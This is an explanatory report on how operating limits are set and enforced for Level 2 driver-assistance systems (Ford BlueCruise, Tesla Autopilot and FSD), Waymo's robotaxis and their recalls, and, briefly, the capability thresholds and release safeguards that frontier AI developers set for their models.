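SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, or partial automation, the car steers, accelerates and brakes, while the driver watches the road and must be ready to take over at any moment. Ford's BlueCruise, Tesla's Autopilot and Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, are all Level 2 systems, despite FSD's name. Driverless robotaxis are Level 4 and have nobody at the wheel to take over.

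By SAE's definition, a Level 2 system recognises and responds to only some hazards, and the driver must handle the rest. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which can recommend changes but not impose them, reported on the two Ford crashes in March 2026. Its report, *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode*, cites decades of research showing that people are bad at watching a machine for rare failures. In a survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), owners of cars from three makers said they were more likely to do other things while the system was on. Depending on the make, 12% to 52% were comfortable treating it as fully self-driving.

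The IIHS also compared older Nissan and BMW models and found that cars with Level 2 systems crashed no less often than similar cars with only crash-avoidance features such as automatic emergency braking. The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said hands-free systems are convenient but do not improve safety (Funk, 2026, *Why hands-free systems in self-driving cars aren’t actually safer*).

### How recalls and recall queries work

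No American authority approves a Level 2 system before it goes on sale. Carmakers certify their own cars to NHTSA's standards, and none of those standards covers partial automation. The manufacturer therefore chooses the system's operational design domain, and no one certifies that limit.

NHTSA acts mainly after something has gone wrong. If it suspects a safety defect, it opens a preliminary evaluation. If the evaluation supports that suspicion, it moves to an engineering analysis, which Electrek (2026) describes as the last step before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall. In a recall, the manufacturer must notify owners and repair the defect for free, often through an over-the-air update if the defect is in software. If a manufacturer refuses to recall its cars, NHTSA has to order the recall and be ready to prove the defect in court.

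A recall query is a later investigation into whether a recall worked. NHTSA opens one if cars keep failing after the repair, or if the recall may have missed cars with the same defect.

A carmaker can leave a suspect driver-assistance feature running while NHTSA builds its case, which may take years, and owners can usually keep using it during that time. A nuclear plant that falls short of its technical specifications, by contrast, has to shut down or follow a set remedy.

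### Two crashes in eight days

BlueCruise has two modes. The hands-free mode works only on certain mapped, limited-access highways, which Ford calls Blue Zones, at cruise speeds of up to 80 mph. The hands-required mode works on most roads with suitable lane markings, at up to 113 mph. Both cars that crashed were 2022 Mustang Mach-Es in hands-free mode.

On the night of 24 February 2024, a Ford with a driver-assistance system hit a stationary Honda in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, killing the Honda's driver. The Ford was travelling at 74.7 mph in a 70 mph zone. The road was straight, dry and lit, and at that speed the Ford's driver had a line of sight to the Honda for about 12 seconds. A car ahead had already changed lanes to avoid it. The Ford's driver had been following directions on the central screen to a charging station.

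The other Ford crashed at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. A Toyota had apparently broken down in the left lane, and another driver had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit the stopped cars at 72.4 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit, and both of their drivers died. The NTSB estimated the Ford driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, about twice the legal limit of 0.08, and thought she had probably been using her phone.

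### Permitted speeds and tested speeds

Drivers could use BlueCruise much faster than safety organisations had tested the car's ability to stop for a stationary vehicle. The NTSB's figures show how far apart the speeds were:

| Speed | What applies at that speed |
|---|---|
| 25 mph | top speed in the US government and IIHS tests of emergency braking for a stopped car when Ford built these cars |
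| 50 mph | top speed in the equivalent European test |
| 62 mph | highest speed at which most new US cars must avoid hitting a stopped car, from September 2029 |
| 65 mph | speed above which Ford's adaptive cruise control ignores stationary vehicles |
| 80 mph | top cruise speed in hands-free mode |
| 90 mph | highest speed at which the 2029 rule requires emergency braking to activate |
| 113 mph | top cruise speed in hands-required mode |

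Ford set the 65 mph threshold because at long range the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and sudden braking for no reason endangers the traffic behind. Emergency braking still works above 65 mph, but it requires strong evidence from the radar and camera combined. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems of this kind to react to a stationary vehicle at night and at highway speed. The NTSB concluded that both crashes were probably outside the capabilities of the cars' collision-avoidance systems.

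The owner's manual warned that the cruise control was not a collision-avoidance system but did not mention the 65 mph threshold. It said emergency braking could detect stationary vehicles at speeds up to the car's maximum, but warned that it performed less well at night.

The 2029 rule might have reduced the harm. The NTSB calculated that braking just early enough to stop a car going 62 mph would slow one going 74 mph to about 39 mph before impact. According to a study it cites, the lower speed would cut the risk of serious or fatal injury from about 76% to less than 1%.

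### Safeguards that drivers could switch off or loosen

In section 2.3.3 of its report, the NTSB examines how Ford combined BlueCruise with the car's other safety systems. It found four deficiencies:

- Drivers could switch off automatic emergency braking and still use BlueCruise.
- Drivers could use BlueCruise without Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control, a feature that reads the posted speed limit and adjusts the car's speed to it.
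- Drivers who did use that feature could set it to cruise at up to 20 mph over the limit.
- Hands-free mode remained available in work zones with reduced speed limits.

Emergency braking was on in both crashes, so the option to disable it did not cause either one. The speed settings mattered more. The Philadelphia car was going about 27 mph over the limit, more than the speed-limit feature allows, so the NTSB inferred that the driver was not using it. With the feature on, the car could still have gone through the work zone at 65 mph. At 45 mph, the driver would have had nearly eight seconds to see the stopped cars instead of about five, and the car would have been within the speed range where its emergency braking had done well in the European tests.

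The NTSB praised Ford for confining hands-free mode to Blue Zones, because the car enforces that limit without relying on the driver. Ford could have limited speed the same way, since the car already had mapped speed limits and a camera that could read road signs, but it left the choice of speed to the driver. The NTSB wrote that expecting drivers to understand the system's weaknesses while judging the risk of speeding is "not an effective safety strategy".

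### A timer that brief glances reset

In hands-free mode, a camera on the steering column tracks where the driver is looking. A driver who looks away from the road for five seconds gets a warning, then more insistent ones, and eventually the car slows to about 6 mph or stops. However, looking back at the road for only 0.2 seconds could restart the five-second timer, which weakens this limit on inattention.

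In the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver looked at the central screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds. After each look he turned back to the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. He spent four of the five seconds looking away, but never long enough at once to trigger a warning, and the software classified him as attentive. A driver could avoid a warning by glancing briefly at the road, much as a Therac-25 operator could clear a pause by pressing one key.

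He had also received warnings 29 and 8 seconds before the impact. He looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. Euro NCAP, which rates new cars in Europe, now expects a car to warn drivers who look away for a total of 10 seconds within any 30, and the count restarts only after they watch the road for two seconds. A monitor built to that standard would probably have reached its threshold before his last few glances away.

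The Philadelphia driver appeared to be looking straight ahead for the last five seconds. But a camera image showed her holding what looked like a phone, which the NTSB judged to be at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put a test driver in the same position in another Mach-E, and when he looked at the phone, the system recorded him as looking through the windscreen.

### Ford's reply

Ford told CarPro that the NTSB had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". Ford also called alcohol impairment "a key factor in these incidents" and promised to take the recommendations seriously. Ford's claim about defects is compatible with the NTSB's criticism of the design, because Ford intended the cruise control to ignore stationary vehicles above 65 mph.

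Alcohol was a factor in the Philadelphia crash, but in San Antonio the NTSB ruled out that the Ford driver was intoxicated. The driver of the stationary Honda there was affected by alcohol, which may explain why the car had stopped. The NTSB attributed both crashes partly to distraction and overreliance on the automation. According to Shepardson, Homendy said that Ford's updated version of BlueCruise would not have prevented either crash.

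The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More* reports that Ford also argues its technology is safer than driving unassisted if drivers pay attention, and says customers have travelled more than half a billion miles with it. But whether drivers pay attention is disputed. Ford had reported 32 crashes in which it suspected its automation was on, three of them fatal. That is about 0.6 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, a rate that is hard to interpret without one for ordinary drivers on the same highways. The count may also be too low, since Ford learned of the San Antonio crash only two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum.

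Before launching BlueCruise, Ford found in its own research that drivers might misunderstand the system. Jacobs, in *Ford's hands-free BlueCruise under federal safety review following fatal crashes*, describes an early trial with a rival General Motors system. In that trial, 80% of participants missed critical cues when the system disengaged, and a quarter assumed the car could steer itself if the lane markings disappeared. Ford then changed its displays and the wording of its alerts, and says it has found no sign of confusion since the launch.

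### Autopilot and the driver's choice of road

In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. It was the first fatal crash involving partial automation that the NTSB investigated. Autopilot monitored the driver's attention by measuring the force of his hands on the steering wheel, and it had detected them for a total of 25 seconds in 37 minutes of use. In 2017 the NTSB advised Tesla and five other carmakers to prevent drivers from using such systems in conditions the systems were not designed for. It also asked for a better way to check that drivers were paying attention.

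Tesla answered that design-domain limits do not apply to a Level 2 system, because the driver decides where using it is acceptable. That fits SAE's definition, which makes the driver responsible for whatever the car misses, but it also makes all the operating limits advisory. Ford's Blue Zones show that a carmaker can enforce some of these limits, although in hands-required mode Ford also leaves the choice of road largely to the driver.

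In 2021 NHTSA began investigating Teslas that had hit parked emergency vehicles. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2.03 million cars (Digital Trends, *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*). The fix was a software update that made Autopilot's warnings more prominent, added checks when drivers turned on its steering, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly ignored the warnings. The update did not restrict Autopilot to particular roads.

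NHTSA opened a recall query in April 2024 because cars with the update had continued to crash. It noted that owners had to opt in to part of the repair and that drivers could easily reverse it.

Tesla now also monitors drivers with a cabin camera, but some have found ways to evade it. According to a Russian summary, *43 водителя Tesla засняли спящими за рулём с включенным автопилотом* (2026), NBC found at least 43 videos of Tesla owners asleep or distracted with the system on, 17 of them published in 2026. Some drivers wore sunglasses to stop the camera from tracking their eyes, and others blocked it with a doll's head or a photograph of themselves. One Californian admitted sleeping at the wheel and gave improvements in the system as the reason.

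In October 2026 a Tesla drove through cones and flares on a closed stretch of Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on, but investigators had not confirmed that the system was active, according to Digital Trends.

### Full Self-Driving in poor visibility

In October 2024 NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD after four crashes in glare, fog or dust. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) explains why the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, in March 2026. By then it had identified nine such crashes, one of them fatal. The analysis covers about 3.2 million cars.

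Thick fog impairs any camera's view. NHTSA alleges a defect in the car's degradation detection system, a run-time monitor that should detect when the cameras' view is impaired and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the view, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact.

Tesla began developing an update to this monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it, which does not mean it would have prevented them. NHTSA added that limitations in Tesla's data could have led the company to under-report crashes of this kind.

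### Why radar matters at the edge of the envelope

In mid-2021 Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone, and introduced the degradation detection system by software update. Radar works much better than a camera in fog and dust, and is not affected by sun glare. A car with both can also compare their readings. If the radar detects a vehicle ahead where the camera shows an empty road, one of them is wrong, and the car can warn the driver without determining which one.

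A car that relies only on cameras has to determine from its images whether those images are good enough. This is difficult because a washed-out picture of an empty road can look much like a washed-out picture of a road with a car on it. Adding cameras is of limited help because fog affects them all at once, so they are not independent protections like those Rasmussen describes in nuclear plants.

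Tesla defends using cameras alone by arguing that sensors that disagree create a risk of their own. Elon Musk, its chief executive, has said that conflicting data confuse the system, according to 新浪财经's *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (2026), a Chinese article labelled as AI-generated. According to the same article, Tesla fitted its own high-precision radar to some cars but dropped it because it added more noise than useful signal.

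The Philadelphia crash gives this argument some support. Ford's radar probably detected the stopped car 0.4 seconds before impact, but the camera did not detect a threat and the car did not brake. Carmakers are reluctant to brake on radar alone because it can mistake bridges for obstacles. When the sensors disagree, the system has to choose which one to rely on in deciding whether to brake. It could warn the driver without making that choice, although drivers would soon ignore a warning that came too often.

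Tesla also said in April 2025 that it had developed "direct photon-counting" and that this eliminated the effect of glare on its cameras. Almost a year later, NHTSA wrote that it did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it.

### NHTSA's questions of July 2026

On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests, with a reply due by 12 August. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks for everything connected with "Radar Saves Us", an internal document that Tesla had already given the agency. NHTSA thought the document relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of using cameras alone. The letter does not describe the document's contents, and the document's title alone proves little.

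NHTSA also asked how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, to establish its "operating envelope". These figures could provide a validated limit for FSD, but the agency allowed for the possibility that Tesla has no such figures. NHTSA asked why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in a 2024 update, and whether the company tested the effect on drivers.

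The letter lists 15 public statements, along with a question about whether each is accurate. Tesla wrote on X that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and Musk wrote that it "can operate in all conditions". When a user asked whether he could text while driving, Musk replied: "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". In its manual, Tesla tells drivers to watch the road at all times. If a limit is only advisory, the advice has to be consistent, but Tesla and its chief executive were publicly contradicting it.

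Tesla could face penalties of up to about $139 million for failing to answer fully. 新浪财经's article treated the investigation as still under way in early December 2026. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) had reported further deaths in November. Redactions in the federal records make it hard for the public to judge what part the software played.

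### How much is evidence of commercial motive

Both companies sell these features directly. Ford's hands-free mode requires a subscription, and FSD has cost $99 a month since Tesla halved the price in April 2024. The companies therefore have a reason to make the systems work in many places with few interruptions, but that does not show that revenue determined any particular limit.

The case that Ford had a commercial motive rests mostly on inference. Ford gives a technical reason for the 65 mph threshold. Customers might well be less willing to pay for a system that held them to the speed limit or warned them more often, which could explain the 20 mph allowance and the lenient timer. The NTSB does not accuse Ford of this. It writes that carmakers are "balancing convenience, functionality, and safety considerations" without federal guidance.

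Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, encouraged drivers to rely on FSD while selling it to them. Tesla promoted the system on X by telling customers that for $99 a month their car would become their own robotaxi "under your supervision". Musk shared a video of a driver making espresso and reclining the seat with FSD engaged.

Tesla's reasons for removing the radar and softening the alert are less clear. Leaving out the radar saves money, but Tesla's stated reasons are technical. Tesla may have wanted a quieter alert to make FSD more pleasant to use, or it may have been responding to false alarms. NHTSA has asked for the emails, meeting notes and test records behind "Radar Saves Us", and for the studies behind the change to the alert.

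## Waymo's robotaxis, 2025–2026: limits changed by fleet-wide software updates

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs all of its own cars as driverless taxis and can change how they drive overnight, whereas Ford and Tesla sell their cars and depend on the owners to use them within limits. Between December 2025 and November 2026, Waymo filed five recalls of its driving software. The three with the fullest records concern stopped school buses, flooded roads and closed freeway lanes. Each time, Waymo updated the software or restricted the fleet, and similar incidents followed.

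### One operator for the whole fleet

Waymo's system is Level 4, so it works only within set areas or conditions and has to stop safely by itself if something fails, as NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) explains. Waymo sets these limits, called the operational design domain (ODD), and can narrow them for every car at once. It restricted 3,791 cars in one day, whereas owners had to opt in to part of the repair when Tesla recalled Autopilot.

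Waymo loses fares when it narrows the ODD. It aims to provide one million trips a week by the end of 2026, according to Technology Magazine's *Waymo Targets One Million Weekly Autonomous Trips by 2026*. At that volume and an illustrative $20 a trip, stopping the whole fleet for a day would cost about $2.9 million. Waymo can also suspend service in one city, on one type of road or in one kind of weather. Averaged across 15 metropolitan areas, closing one for a day would cost about $190,000, so a short local restriction is much cheaper than shutting down a reactor.

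Software confines the cars to a mapped service area. In California, Waymo chooses this area within a larger certified limit, set by its permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). In November 2025 the DMV extended the permit to the entire Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California (CBS News, *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*, 2025). Waymo had announced no timetable for serving the new areas.

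Waymo also restricts service based on weather. It monitors forecasts, official alerts and live conditions, and may pause service during intense rain or when flash floods are possible, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026). In uncertain situations on the road, a person elsewhere gives the car information or advice, which is called remote assistance.

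As a last resort, Waymo can suspend service in a whole city, but that does not by itself remove its cars from the streets. When the power failed in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars halted in the middle of the road. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) reports that at least a hundred taxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped abruptly in traffic in one city the following April. Stopping may be a safe fallback for one car, but it can block a city's traffic if the whole fleet stops at once.

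Tesla launched its Cybercab robotaxi in Austin, Texas, in September 2026, and NHTSA opened an investigation a day later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). NHTSA is auditing Tesla's certification that the car meets federal vehicle standards. Waymo's recalls instead concern how its software behaves in traffic, and a valid certificate would not show that a Cybercab can recognise a flooded road.

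### Leaving the domain and failing inside it

A driverless car can get into trouble by entering conditions that its designers excluded from its ODD, such as a storm too heavy for its sensors. The remedy is to detect the edge of the ODD earlier, or to give the car a better way of stopping once it has left the ODD. A car can also mishandle conditions that it was supposed to handle. Its makers then have to improve the driving software, or exclude those conditions until they have.

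An operator can quickly exclude a condition from its operating limits, but it must then be able to recognise that condition before a car gets there. This is easy for a road on a map, but flooding is hard to recognise in time because water can rise in minutes.

### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but kept going. The current swept it into Salado Creek. KSAT's *Waymo temporarily pauses San Antonio operations after vehicle entered flooded road* (2026) reported that 4.42 inches of rain had fallen at the city's airport. Waymo had operated in San Antonio only since February.

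Waymo suspended service in the city and restricted the whole fleet the same day. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the defect report Waymo filed with NHTSA, the company used weather controls and map changes to exclude "additional operating conditions" with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. Four days later, its internal Safety Board decided to recall all 3,791 cars.

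By Waymo's account, this was a failure inside the ODD. The car was allowed on the road and its sensors detected the water, but the software made the wrong decision. The restrictions kept cars away from such roads but did not fix the software error. Waymo was still developing the final remedy, and NHTSA (2026) told it to file an amended report describing it.

The restrictions failed in Atlanta a month later. On 20 May, a storm flooded streets there before the National Weather Service had issued a flash flood advisory, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026). Waymo said such alerts were only one of its inputs. One of its cars had to be recovered, and "a handful" of others got stuck for a time.

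Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for the newspaper, was in a Waymo that got stuck three times, and her 20-minute commute took two and a half hours. The car first pulled into a flooded church car park, and a customer service agent had to reverse it out. It then drove into a flooded road at normal speed. Under a bridge, it took the lane with more water, although cars in the other lane were moving easily.

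The car in San Antonio slowed for the water, but Knudsen said hers did not slow for the second flood, so software that stopped whenever it detected deep water might not have helped there. The weather controls also can help only if someone can forecast the cause of the flood. The newspaper asked how a car would respond to a burst water main, and Waymo did not answer.

Waymo suspended service in Atlanta, Nashville and four Texas cities, including San Antonio. It resumed service in some of them within days and promised to further limit its cars' access to areas where flash floods could occur.

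San Francisco's storm of 18 November 2026 was a harder test, with the most rain for that date since 1918. This time Waymo had watched the forecast and, hours before the storm, reduced its fleet, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). It suspended service across the Bay Area shortly after 11 a.m., but at least five cars were stranded in flooded streets. One passenger waited half an hour before remote staff moved her car to another lane. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* described another car blocking traffic at a flooded junction. The smaller fleet presumably meant fewer stranded cars, but those still on the road had to detect the water themselves.

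### Closed lanes on freeways

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025, in the Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. Baron reports in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that before the launch, Pierre Kreitmann, a software engineering director at Waymo, pointed out that collisions are more severe at higher speeds and that roadworks and police activity can differ between freeways and city streets. A year later, California banned the cars from its freeways over roadworks and police activity.

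In Phoenix, one Waymo car on 11 April 2026 and five more on 19 April drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its ability to identify closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

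Waymo said in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the May incidents may have happened because the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Better recognition alone would not correct the second fault, because a car can detect a row of cones and still drive through it if the software ranks something else as more dangerous.

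Both are failures inside the ODD, since Waymo had approved its cars for freeways and any freeway driver has to cope with lane closures. Waymo used both kinds of remedy. Its software update improved recognition, changed the priorities and made cars slow down if they might be in a construction zone. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures in advance and to give more remote assistance to cars that entered one. The recall covered 3,871 cars. Waymo began the update on 16 June, started returning to freeways on 25 June and finished updating the fleet on 29 June.

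Advance information helps only with planned, correctly reported closures. It cannot help with a traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back the vehicles behind them to clear the road ahead. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars running a traffic break on Interstate 280. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to make it slow down.

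The DMV has stop authority, the power to halt operation without the consent of those who profit from it. It used this power on 11 November, six days after the Burlingame incident, to bar Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the DMV called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the new incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action. The ban will last until Waymo demonstrates an effective remedy.

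Waymo then withdrew from freeways in its other markets, where the DMV has no power. It said the Route 101 incidents had caused no collisions or injuries (The Straits Times, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). On 19 November it filed two more recalls. One was for closed freeway lanes, with the remedy still in development, and the other was for junctions where an officer directs traffic by hand. The the second recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's signal and something then briefly blocked its view of the officer (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*). Waymo told Engadget that the recalls were "standard steps" as it expands into more complex driving (*Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*).

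### Stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. Cars on city streets can expect to meet these buses on school mornings, so stopping for them was clearly within Waymo's ODD.

Waymo's cars had a feature to stop them obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. A car waiting for a school bus could then wrongly calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive off while the stop arm was still out. The feature was not known to have caused this before the release. Waymo gave this explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

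Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. NHTSA opened an investigation in October after a television station showed a Waymo driving round a bus in Atlanta. Since the fleet was covering about two million miles a week, NHTSA (2025) thought other such incidents had very likely occurred. Waymo's engineers found the fault in October, and the company installed a fix on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It filed the recall in December.

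On 20 November the Austin school district, which had documented 19 incidents, asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. (KSAT, *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*, 2025) until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Those hours cover about a third of the day, including both rush hours. Four days later an NHTSA official asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving during those hours or planned to (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025).

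Waymo refused the district's request to halt during school hours. *Waymo’s Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting Off School Buses* (Wilkins, 2025) quotes the district's police chief, who told CNN that the company "did not agree with our risk assessment". Waymo said its software changes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), and its chief safety officer said the updated cars did better than human drivers around school buses. But CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that by 1 December the district had recorded a 20th violation, this one after the software changes were complete. By late January it had recorded 23, and Atlanta's schools had also asked for a halt during school hours, according to Education Week (2026), though neither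 district had the power to order one.

In one of the later incidents, at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up pupils on East Oltorf Street. The Austin district had wanted no Waymo cars operating at that hour. The car sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

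The November correction could not have prevented this, because the car stopped properly and moved off only after a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer. The Therac-25 similarly had two unrelated faults that caused the same harm, and correcting one left the other in place. Waymo would need to change its remote assistance, for example by training the staff, sending them a clearer picture or keeping the car still whenever its own sensors indicate a bus. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published its preliminary report in March, so it is not known why the assistant gave the wrong answer.

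In November 2026 NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 into the school-bus recall, covering 2,895 cars. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency as saying that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the remedy date. Austin's count of 23 in January consisted mostly of earlier incidents, so NHTSA presumably has many later incidents, or incidents from other cities. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had received no citations since March. That is some evidence of improvement, but schools were closed for part of that period, and a car can pass a bus without anyone issuing a citation.

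### Expansion and the crash record

Waymo kept expanding throughout these episodes. It offered driverless rides in five cities in November 2025 and in 15 metropolitan areas a year later. In August 2026, between the return to freeways and the California ban, it expanded its service in Sacramento, the Bay Area and San Diego, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026).

Waymo's main defence is its crash record. In late 2025 it claimed 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same cities, and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that its cars are safer than human drivers. By November 2026 Waymo claimed 95% fewer serious crashes. In Los Angeles, crashes involving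 its cars tripled in a year as it put more of them on the road, but the Los Angeles Times found that crashes per mile were falling.

If these figures are right, they support a good argument against the Austin district's request. Passengers who could not take a Waymo at 8 a.m. would mostly travel in cars with human drivers, who crash more often and also pass school buses, as five did on East Oltorf Street. The district might have protected its pupils from one danger while slightly increasing other risks for everyone on the road.

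But crash rates are a poor measure of the three defects, because Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus fault and the construction-zone incidents cited here caused none. Relying on them would be similar to BP's mistake at Texas City, where it took a falling injury rate as evidence that its process safety was sound. If a car passes a stopped school bus without hitting a child, crash statistics count the mile as safe. Useful measures would count near misses, such as illegal passes per thousand encounters with a stopped bus, for both Waymo and human drivers. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's Safety Board considered how often human drivers pass buses illegally, but the recall report includes no figures.

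An average over many miles also doesn't show that a fleet's cars can fail together. Human drivers make mistakes for their own reasons and mostly at different times, but Waymo's cars run the same software, so if one mishandles a closure, others may too. Seven drove into closed lanes on the same day. The August 2025 release had a similar effect over a longer period, when one change to how the cars predicted traffic gave thousands of them a fault around school buses. Shared software also lets Waymo correct all the cars together, as it did in November, which isn't possible with human drivers.

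### Whether anyone has blamed commercial pressure

By late November 2026, no investigator had publicly blamed commercial pressure for any of the three defects. The recall reports, which Waymo wrote, do not mention it. The DMV cited repeated incursions into construction zones, not Waymo's motives, and the federal investigations of the school-bus incidents were unfinished. California state senator Dave Cortese did accuse Waymo in November 2025 of taking a "tremendous risk" in its "ambition to scale as quickly as they can". He is a critic who wants local control over robotaxis, and he spoke before the flood and freeway incidents.

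Waymo's conduct gives mixed evidence. It restricted the fleet on the day of the San Antonio flood, suspended service in six cities in May and stopped using freeways even in states that had not asked it to. A company that put revenue first would have been slower to take any of these steps. Leaving the freeways probably hurt Waymo most, because without them some trips are longer or more expensive than the same trip with Uber or Lyft.

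In Austin, Waymo kept its cars running during the hours when the school district said children were at risk. A pause for rain ends within a day or so, whereas the district wanted the cars off the road for eight hours every school day, with no fixed end. Production pressure would make a company more willing to accept the first restriction than the second. So would a sincere belief that the software was fixed and the cars were safer than the alternative, which is the reason Waymo gave. Waymo's internal risk assessment might show which mattered more, but the company has not published it.

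## Frontier AI models, 2025–2026: release limits set by their developers

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, set capability levels above which a model needs stronger protection, and they restrict who may use it with which tools. They can't list the conditions of use the way Waymo can name the roads and weather in which its cars may drive, because their models draft letters, repair software and, with the right tools, operate other computers. Both companies write their own limits, run most of the tests, and can revise the limits and the tests.

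### Capability thresholds and safeguards

The main limits on a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) concern what it could do or help somebody do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each area has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". In cybersecurity, a model reaches "High" if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help.

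OpenAI may release a model rated High only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model rated Critical also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified them.

Many of the safeguards restrict users, tools and networks. A developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, monitor how people use it, reserve some functions for vetted customers, or block its internet access. Together, these measures resemble an operating envelope that varies by customer. For example, an ordinary subscriber may be allowed to use the model to write a web page but not to write code that attacks one, while a security firm may be allowed to do both.

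A model can cross one of these thresholds without anyone running it harder, because it becomes more capable in training or somebody gives it better tools. This makes the margin below a threshold hard to measure. OpenAI treats the result of any single test as a lower bound on a model's capability, since people may later find ways to get more out of the model. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross one of the company's thresholds for automated AI research, but wrote that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026).

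### Who can change a limit

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The company's leaders can reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated member of staff decide whether a risk assessment is good enough for the company to go ahead. Anthropic's board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board.

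Anthropic published eight versions of this policy between September 2023 and May 2026, four of them from February 2026 onwards. Some changes tightened it. In April 2026, for example, the Trust gained the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. In 2024, Anthropic loosened the policy by lengthening the interval between rounds of tests from three months to six, after finishing one round three days past its own deadline. It argued, plausibly, that a tight deadline produces rushed tests. The owner of a nuclear reactor would have had to convince the NRC before making a similar change.

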